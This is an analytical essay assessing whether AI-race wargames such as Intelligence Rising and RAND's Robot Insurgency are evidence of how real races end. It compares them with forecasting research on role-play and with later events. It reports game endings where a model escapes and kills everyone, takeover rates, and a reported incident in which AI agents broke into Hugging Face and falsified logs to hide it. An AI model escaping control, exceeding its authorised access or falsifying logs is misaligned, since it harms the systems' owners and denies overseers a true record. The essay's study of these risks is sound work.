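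His later statements are weak evidence of how the exercise ended. He considers it "a distinct possibility" that the darker view of AI risk is correct, and he wants governments to take the danger of severe misalignment very seriously. But an official in his position would also have read intelligence reports and talked to the heads of AI companies, which could also have shaped his views. Time reports that his concern grew while he was in office but does not attribute the change to the exercise.

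Sullivan later revealed one of its assumptions in a January 2026 interview with Tina Nguyen of The Verge, *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. Nguyen asked whether he had ever run a scenario in which the private sector's interests won out over the government's. He said the scenarios had assumed the United States would keep its export controls on advanced chips, and that this may have been "a failure of imagination" on his part. By then, President Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, the company's second most powerful chip, with the US government taking 25 per cent.

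The exercise therefore left out a policy that the United States later adopted. Sullivan had some reason to assume the controls would stay, since Biden's administration had built on controls that the first Trump administration pursued. Still, a hundred more runs on the same assumption would have taught officials nothing about a race in which the controls were lifted, and no confidence bound accounts for this kind of error. Publishing the scenario might have helped, because someone outside the government could have asked what would happen if a later president changed course.

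### Why results stay private

Secrecy laws prevent Sullivan from publishing. Other organisers have said little publicly about why they release so few records, so readers have to guess at some of their reasons.

Confidentiality is an obvious reason to withhold records. A serving official who plays the president and orders a strike on Chinese data centres won't want it reported in the press, and if she expects it to be, she will play more cautiously or decline to take part. Removing names may not be enough to protect participants. The first run of Robot Insurgency included only one current or former government principal, so anyone who knew the guest list could identify that person from a transcript that gave each speaker's seniority.

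Clients may also object to publication. Those of *Intelligence Rising* included AI companies and insurers. A company that learns from a game how its managers would respond to a rival's breakthrough has good reason to keep that from the rival. If organisers published only the games whose clients agreed, universities and student groups would probably be overrepresented.

These are good reasons to withhold transcripts, but they don't explain why there are no totals. Reporting that nine of 43 games ended in war, for example, wouldn't identify anyone or reveal any company's strategy.

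The games' purpose may explain more. According to Time, the moderators of an *Intelligence Rising* game in Paris aimed to communicate urgency rather than model the future perfectly. Gruetzemacher, who led the game, hoped the players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". He also told Axios, for its 2025 article on *Intelligence Rising*, that it would be great to help the Trump administration realise that developing AI responsibly requires some coordination.

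A game can give players a better sense of the danger without anyone recording how it ended, so filling in a form afterwards is just extra work. A tally could even weaken the lesson if it showed that many games ended quietly. Nothing suggests that the organisers have hidden such a result, and they have been frank about the game's limits. But readers have to take more on trust because the organisers hold the records and also hope to persuade.

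### The games that people retell

The Paris game had twelve players, including former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. In the turn when human-level AI came within reach, no team spent anything on safety research. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped through security flaws and killed everyone with nanotechnology.

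Perrigo warns his readers that the researchers behind the game expect powerful and probably dangerous AI within a few years, and that the rules reflect this expectation. His reporting is responsible, and it adds one run to the evidence. But a run in which four teams agreed on inspections would have made a much weaker opening for a magazine feature, so runs like that may be less likely to be reported.

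Selective reporting of this kind can make catastrophe look much more common than it is. Suppose that 20 of 100 games end in catastrophe, and that people publish accounts of half of those games but only one in 20 of the rest. The public then has ten accounts of catastrophe and four of other outcomes. About 71 per cent of the published games end in catastrophe, although the true rate is 20 per cent and every account may be accurate.

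Most information about individual free-form games comes from players who chose to write about them, so the same caution applies to the unresolved coup in Berkeley and the approaching world war in Warsaw. Players do sometimes write up good endings. Kwa described a game that the humans won easily, though mainly to explain why the next game went so differently.

Press coverage also tends to make patterns from the games sound more certain than they are. Axios opened its article by stating that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. The games can illustrate that alarm and show how well-informed people come to act recklessly, but they can't validate it, because the designers chose how fast AI would advance and what would count as winning.

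### What a usable record would contain

To check a claim about how the games end, a reader would need the opening scenario, the briefing for each role, the rules as the facilitator applied them, and the players' backgrounds. The reader would also need a log of the actions, dice rolls and facilitator's rulings in each turn, and a record of how each game ended, according to definitions the organiser wrote before the first game.

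An organiser might count a run as a war only if one state's armed forces attack another's territory or forces, which excludes cyber operations. A run might count as a deal only if the agreement is still in force when play stops and no party is secretly breaking it. The Warsaw game would be neither, because it stopped after a pause had collapsed and while the powers were mobilising. The list of outcomes therefore also needs an entry for unresolved games, or somebody has to predict the next turn and record the prediction as a result.

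The organiser should also list each game publicly before it takes place, as medical researchers register clinical trials. Games that break up early or end in boredom would then still be counted.

Each of the main AI-race wargame series played by people publishes part of this kind of record, but none appears to publish all of it.

| Part of the record | *Intelligence Rising* | RAND's Robot Insurgency | AI Futures Project |
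|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario and roles | Described | Described | Described briefly |
| Rules | Main rules and sample cards | Fixed format, with small changes between runs | Short summary |
| Players' backgrounds | Broad categories | Seniority and type of employer for each run | Some participants' own accounts |
| Course of play | Recurring patterns with examples | Points raised, usually with the number of groups | Participants' accounts of a few games |
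| Endings | Phrases such as "quite a few games" | None, since sessions end with advice | No count |

RAND comes closest for its own purpose, although a reader can't connect each group's advice to the people who gave it.

The work involved in keeping records is a weaker excuse for missing ones than it may seem. The 43 *Intelligence Rising* games took almost 200 hours. A notetaker who attended them all and spent as long again tidying the log would have worked about 400 hours, or ten working weeks over nearly four years. That would have been a real burden for a small charity whose facilitators often worked unpaid, but it is small compared with the time the players gave.

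Organisers could meet most of the confidentiality concerns by publishing teams' actions without names, leaving out the conversation, and waiting a year or two. If a client refused even that, they could still publish the ending. A nearly complete record of endings would greatly narrow the range of possible takeover rates. In the invented example, notes from 17 of the 43 games left the rate of AI takeover anywhere between 14 and 74 per cent. If the organisers had recorded the endings of 40 games and found 14 takeovers, the share among recorded games would again be 35 per cent, but the rate for all 43 would have to be between 33 and 40 per cent.

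## How well role-play has predicted real decisions

Even a complete record of the games would not show whether a real race would end the same way. The direct test is to have people role-play a real dispute whose outcome they don't know, then compare their decision with the real one. Nobody can do this yet for a race to superintelligence, but forecasting researchers have done it for smaller conflicts.

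### Six real disputes

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared role-play with two other ways of predicting what the parties to six disputes would decide. Four of the disputes came from earlier experiments by J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School.

In the role-plays, each participant received one role, such as a union negotiator, and a description of the dispute that stopped before its outcome. Groups negotiated, usually for an hour or less, and then picked the decision that matched theirs from a fixed list. Other participants read about the dispute and chose the most likely decision without role-playing. Green also emailed 558 game theorists, and 21 of them sent forecasts. The role-plays involved 933 people and produced 158 forecasts. Participants who only read about the dispute produced 207, and the game theorists produced 99.

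| Dispute (percentage of forecasts that were correct) | Random choice | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Philco's proposal to a distributor | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| Steel company's investment in new plants | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| Drug company's policy on a disputed drug | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
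| Nurses' pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

Role-play was more than twice as accurate as unaided judgement, which was barely better than choosing at random. In five of the six disputes, more than half of the role-play groups reached the real decision. In the sixth, the artists' protest, only four of the 14 groups had the government concede everything, as the real government did, but nine others ended with something similar.

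The people who relied on unaided judgement had no special knowledge of the disputes, so these figures don't show that role-play predicts decisions better than experts do. In later experiments, about a third of the predictions from experts who used no formal method were correct, compared with 62 per cent of those from role-play.

Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, argued that the design had favoured the game theorists and that role-play's real advantage was probably larger. He left out the drug company, where everyone played a member of the same board. In the other five disputes, where people with conflicting roles dealt with each other, role-players were right 61 per cent of the time and game theorists 28 per cent, which is no better than chance. Students relying on judgement were right 27 per cent of the time in these disputes, according to *Role Play Works*, so the game theorists'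 expertise had barely improved their predictions. Armstrong was not a neutral judge, since much of the role-play data came from his own research.

The size of the advantage is also open to doubt. Green tested the difference between role-players and game theorists as if every forecast were independent, which made the difference highly significant. But forecasts of the same dispute tend to succeed or fail together, much as games led by the same facilitator resemble one another. When each dispute is counted once, role-play beat unaided judgement in all six, which would happen by luck less than 2 per cent of the time. It beat the game theorists in five of the six, and luck would produce a result at least that good about 11 per cent of the time. The game theorists may also have used little game theory. Economics students who rated their explanations for signs that they had applied it gave an average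 of 2.2 out of 10.

Hindsight may also have influenced the descriptions, because someone who describes a dispute after it has ended knows which facts turned out to matter. The football description avoids this problem by drawing on magazine reports from before the negotiations, and the nurses' principal negotiator thought the account of their dispute was fair. But Armstrong made up details of the drug case to make it obvious how extreme the case was. Since all three methods relied on the same descriptions, hindsight casts more doubt on the figure of 64 per cent than on the ranking of the methods.

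### From a pay dispute to an AI race

An AI race resembles these disputes in that a few people make the decisions, a lot is at stake, and each side has to respond to the other. The role-players also didn't need to be eminent, which is encouraging. Eighteen of the 22 groups that played the nurses' dispute, most of them students, reached the real settlement.

But each dispute involved only one decision, with three to six possible outcomes, whereas a game of *Intelligence Rising* has five to seven turns and lets players try almost anything. If a group had a 64 per cent chance of predicting each decision correctly, it would get five in a row right only about 11 per cent of the time. None of the six disputes involved armed force or a technology that nobody had used before. Most students can imagine what a nurse wants from a pay negotiation, but players in an AI wargame have no real case to draw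 on, because no one has ever led a country whose rival was about to deploy a superintelligence.

The experiments therefore support using role-play to predict a single decision when many groups face the same situation and an opponent can respond. In RAND's exercises, every group faces the same situation but has no opponent. *Intelligence Rising* has opponents, but by the time players must decide whether to deploy RTAI, the situation differs from game to game.

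### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

Green also describes Contact Energy, a New Zealand company whose executives role-played their competitors in a new electricity market. In the role-play, the competitors behaved so differently from what the executives expected that the executives ignored the results. A manager later said that the role-play had "already foretold the future".

The most famous story of this kind is about the SIGMA games, which the Pentagon's Joint Staff ran in the 1960s to explore the conflict in Southeast Asia. According to the Hoover Institution, which holds documents from six of them, the games correctly predicted when the United States would start bombing North Vietnam and land marines at Da Nang. They also suggested that the war would involve up to 500,000 American troops and cause massive discontent at home.

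The archive's entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* describes a game held from 6 to 9 April 1964, with three teams of about 15 players and two moves, in which umpires used their judgement rather than fixed rules to decide outcomes. Ford, a senior CIA analyst at the time, recalls in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* that it ended without a decision. In the game, North Vietnam had suffered heavy bombing but was still putting military pressure on the South. The Americans could expand the war and risk bringing in China, or back down and lose prestige. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, furiously called the game rigged.

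Two CIA officers who had played told their director that the game had "seriously underestimated" the influence of American public and congressional opinion. Their criticism is hard to reconcile with the series' reputation for foreseeing the protests, although other games in the series may have done better.

In a second game late that summer, General Earle Wheeler led the team that played North Vietnam. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) reports that Hanoi responded to American escalation by sending more troops south. The game ended with the bombing still under way and South Vietnam worse off than ever, much as the real war developed.

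But officials had already made the same forecast without a game. In March 1964, according to Ford, a working group led by Robert Johnson of the State Department took about two weeks to conclude, with some qualifications, that bombing would not work and that North Vietnam would escalate in response. Johnson was also Kempster's source for the summer game, so this account of the game's success comes from someone who already doubted the bombing.

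The control team could also have ruled the other way. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme, explains in its *Games People Play* (2024) that the team had to guess how much bombing North Vietnam could endure and how the American public would react. The guesses were good, but she suggests they may have been lucky, and officials at the time had reason to distrust them.

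People also tend to remember the games that came true, because a game about a war that never happened makes a much duller story. Schneider, for example, mentions Desert Crossing, a 1990s game that showed how hard it would be to rebuild Iraq after an invasion. Suppose planners ran 500 games during the Cold War and each made five specific predictions, with a 10 per cent chance of any one coming true by luck. About four games would have at least three correct predictions, and those are the ones historians would discuss sixty years later.

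Even the SIGMA record is incomplete. Schneider's team can't find the 1963 game, and Sizer (2025), in *Learning Lessons from American COIN games*, lists a 1965 game whose files are still unreleased. Sizer calls the series "indicative not predictive", partly because the organisers ran each game only once. History also happens only once, and he points out that the real outcome may not have been the most likely one. A single match or mismatch between a game and a war is therefore weak evidence of how good the game was.

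### Games as training for judgement

Many game designers would reply that such scoring misses the point of a wargame. Peter Perla and Ed McGrady, two American wargaming specialists, have argued that a wargame's value comes from the players' experience of making decisions inside a story and living with the consequences. In a 1961 passage quoted by Green, Thomas Schelling wrote that straightforward analysis could not map every route a conflict might take, whereas role-play brings out that complexity. Schneider told an audience at the Hoover Institution that games should not be judged by how accurately they predict. She uses them to study the reasoning and beliefs behind decisions.

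Games can affect how officials think. According to Schneider, Schelling's games about Berlin, played at Camp David, made such an impression that members of the Kennedy administration recalled them during the real crisis. She finds that games most influence people who haven't yet made up their minds, and by the time of the 1964 SIGMA games, the defence secretary already knew what he wanted to do in Vietnam.

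But anyone who adopts this defence can't cite SIGMA as proof that wargames work, or claim that real AI races will probably end badly because the games did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues became much more worried about war after watching their own games, so they evidently treated the games as evidence of what is likely, not just what is possible.

Possibilities are also easy to generate. Learning that the runner-up might attack is useful if officials had overlooked it, but they need some idea of how likely an attack is before they can decide how much to spend on preventing it. Training has a similar problem, because an official who has practised on games in which every treaty collapses may give up too early on a real one.

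### Fast progress and a shelved model

Events since the 43 games allow a few rough comparisons. The fast AI progress in *Intelligence Rising* proved more accurate than the designers' median estimates, to the "chagrin" of Gruetzemacher and colleagues, but that accuracy came from the game's technology tree rather than from role-play. A proper check would compare the game year in which each technology usually appeared with the year in which a real company released it. It could not yet cover the most advanced technologies in the tree, which matter most.

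No team in those games delayed deploying RTAI over safety. In September 2026, however, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

This apparent miss is only a weak test of the games. The players were deciding about the last system in the game, on the last turn, often with a rival ready to deploy. OpenAI's model was an update, as its number suggests, and the company can still release it or a successor later. A company can also use a model internally without releasing it to the public.

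News that a company has postponed an ordinary product should change people's minds only a little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Someone might think it equally likely that companies will always deploy the final system when a rival is close behind and that they will sometimes wait. Both views allow for delays to ordinary products. If the chance of seeing such a delay by now was 80 per cent on the first view and 90 per cent on the second, that person should raise the probability of the second view from 50 to about 53 per cent.

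The delay does count against the broader claim that competition prevents AI companies from ever holding back a model over safety. The games didn't establish that claim, although a reader could easily come away believing it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

RAND published its report on Robot Insurgency nine months before a real attack by AI agents. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. They tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to the Reuters reporting summarised in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

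In RAND's script, too, a week passes before the government learns that AI agents were responsible, but the designers wrote that delay, so any foresight was theirs and did not come from the role-play. The participants contributed the warning, reported by Smith and colleagues, that the right response to one suspect could be the wrong one to another.

The Hugging Face attack was a weak test of that warning because OpenAI could examine its own systems and identify its own agents, while no one controls the agents in the script. A closer test would be an American company's agent breaking into a Chinese government network, because Beijing would have to decide whether Washington had ordered it. A milder version has already happened between allies. VOA also reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

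### A dialogue rather than a deal

Agreements to slow RTAI or build it jointly were rare in *Intelligence Rising*. In September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on advanced AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* cites the Chinese foreign ministry's account, which also includes a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

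The announcement doesn't commit either country to slow, share or jointly control advanced AI, so it would not count as a deal in a game, and it doesn't show that the games were too pessimistic. It is closer to the back channel that participants in Robot Insurgency wanted ready before a crisis.

Even the channel will take work to set up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

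Facilitators of earlier games noticed that a serious accident made agreement easier. A dialogue announced two months after the Hugging Face attack fits that pattern, but VOA describes the two governments as continuing talks, so the attack may not have brought them together.

*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 11 November 2026) quoted the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the dialogue was now established, though he also described the channel as one the two countries were still setting up. He expected them to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release. The dialogue could achieve all of this while both countries kept racing to build advanced AI.

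### Claims that could be scored by 2030

Some patterns from the games are specific enough to turn into questions with dates.

| Pattern in the games | Question to score | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals rarely agree to slow AI | Will the United States and China sign a binding limit on training or deploying frontier models by the end of 2029? | A vague statement could pass for a limit |
| Signatories often cheat | Will either country be caught breaking such a limit within two years of signing? | There has to be an agreement first, and cheating may stay secret |
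| Rivals steal the leader's model | Will a developer or government confirm the theft of a frontier model's weights by the end of 2028? | Victims may keep quiet |
| Developers don't wait when a rival is close | If a model fails its developer's safety tests and a rival has a comparable one, does the developer postpone release? | Outsiders seldom see the tests |
| A change of American president upsets agreements | Will the AI dialogue still meet in the year after the January 2029 inauguration? | It is a single event |

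The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* linked the worst disruption to a change from a Democratic to a Republican president. With a Republican in office until January 2029, the next such change can't come before 2033, so the 2029 inauguration can test only the broader claim about presidential transitions.

Organisers would also have to state a probability in advance. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 10 per cent forecast of a binding limit would score 0.01 if no limit came and 0.81 if one did. Lower scores are better, and forecasters average them over many questions.

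If a government sees a game end in war and avoids the war by changing its policy, the forecast counts as a miss, even though it may have been right about the old policy. The SIGMA games don't have this problem because the Johnson administration ignored them.

A good score alone would not show that playing helped, since plenty of people who have never seen a wargame expect no treaty by 2029. Green's design therefore compares role-players with people who only read the briefing, and the decision about the incident channel is about the right size for such a test. An organiser could list four or five possible agreements on when the two governments would notify each other. Twenty groups would role-play the American and Chinese delegations, while 20 similar groups would read the same material and make a prediction. The organiser would publish both sets of forecasts before the governments decided.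 One such question would prove little, but over ten questions, luck alone would put the role-players closer on at least nine only about 1 per cent of the time.
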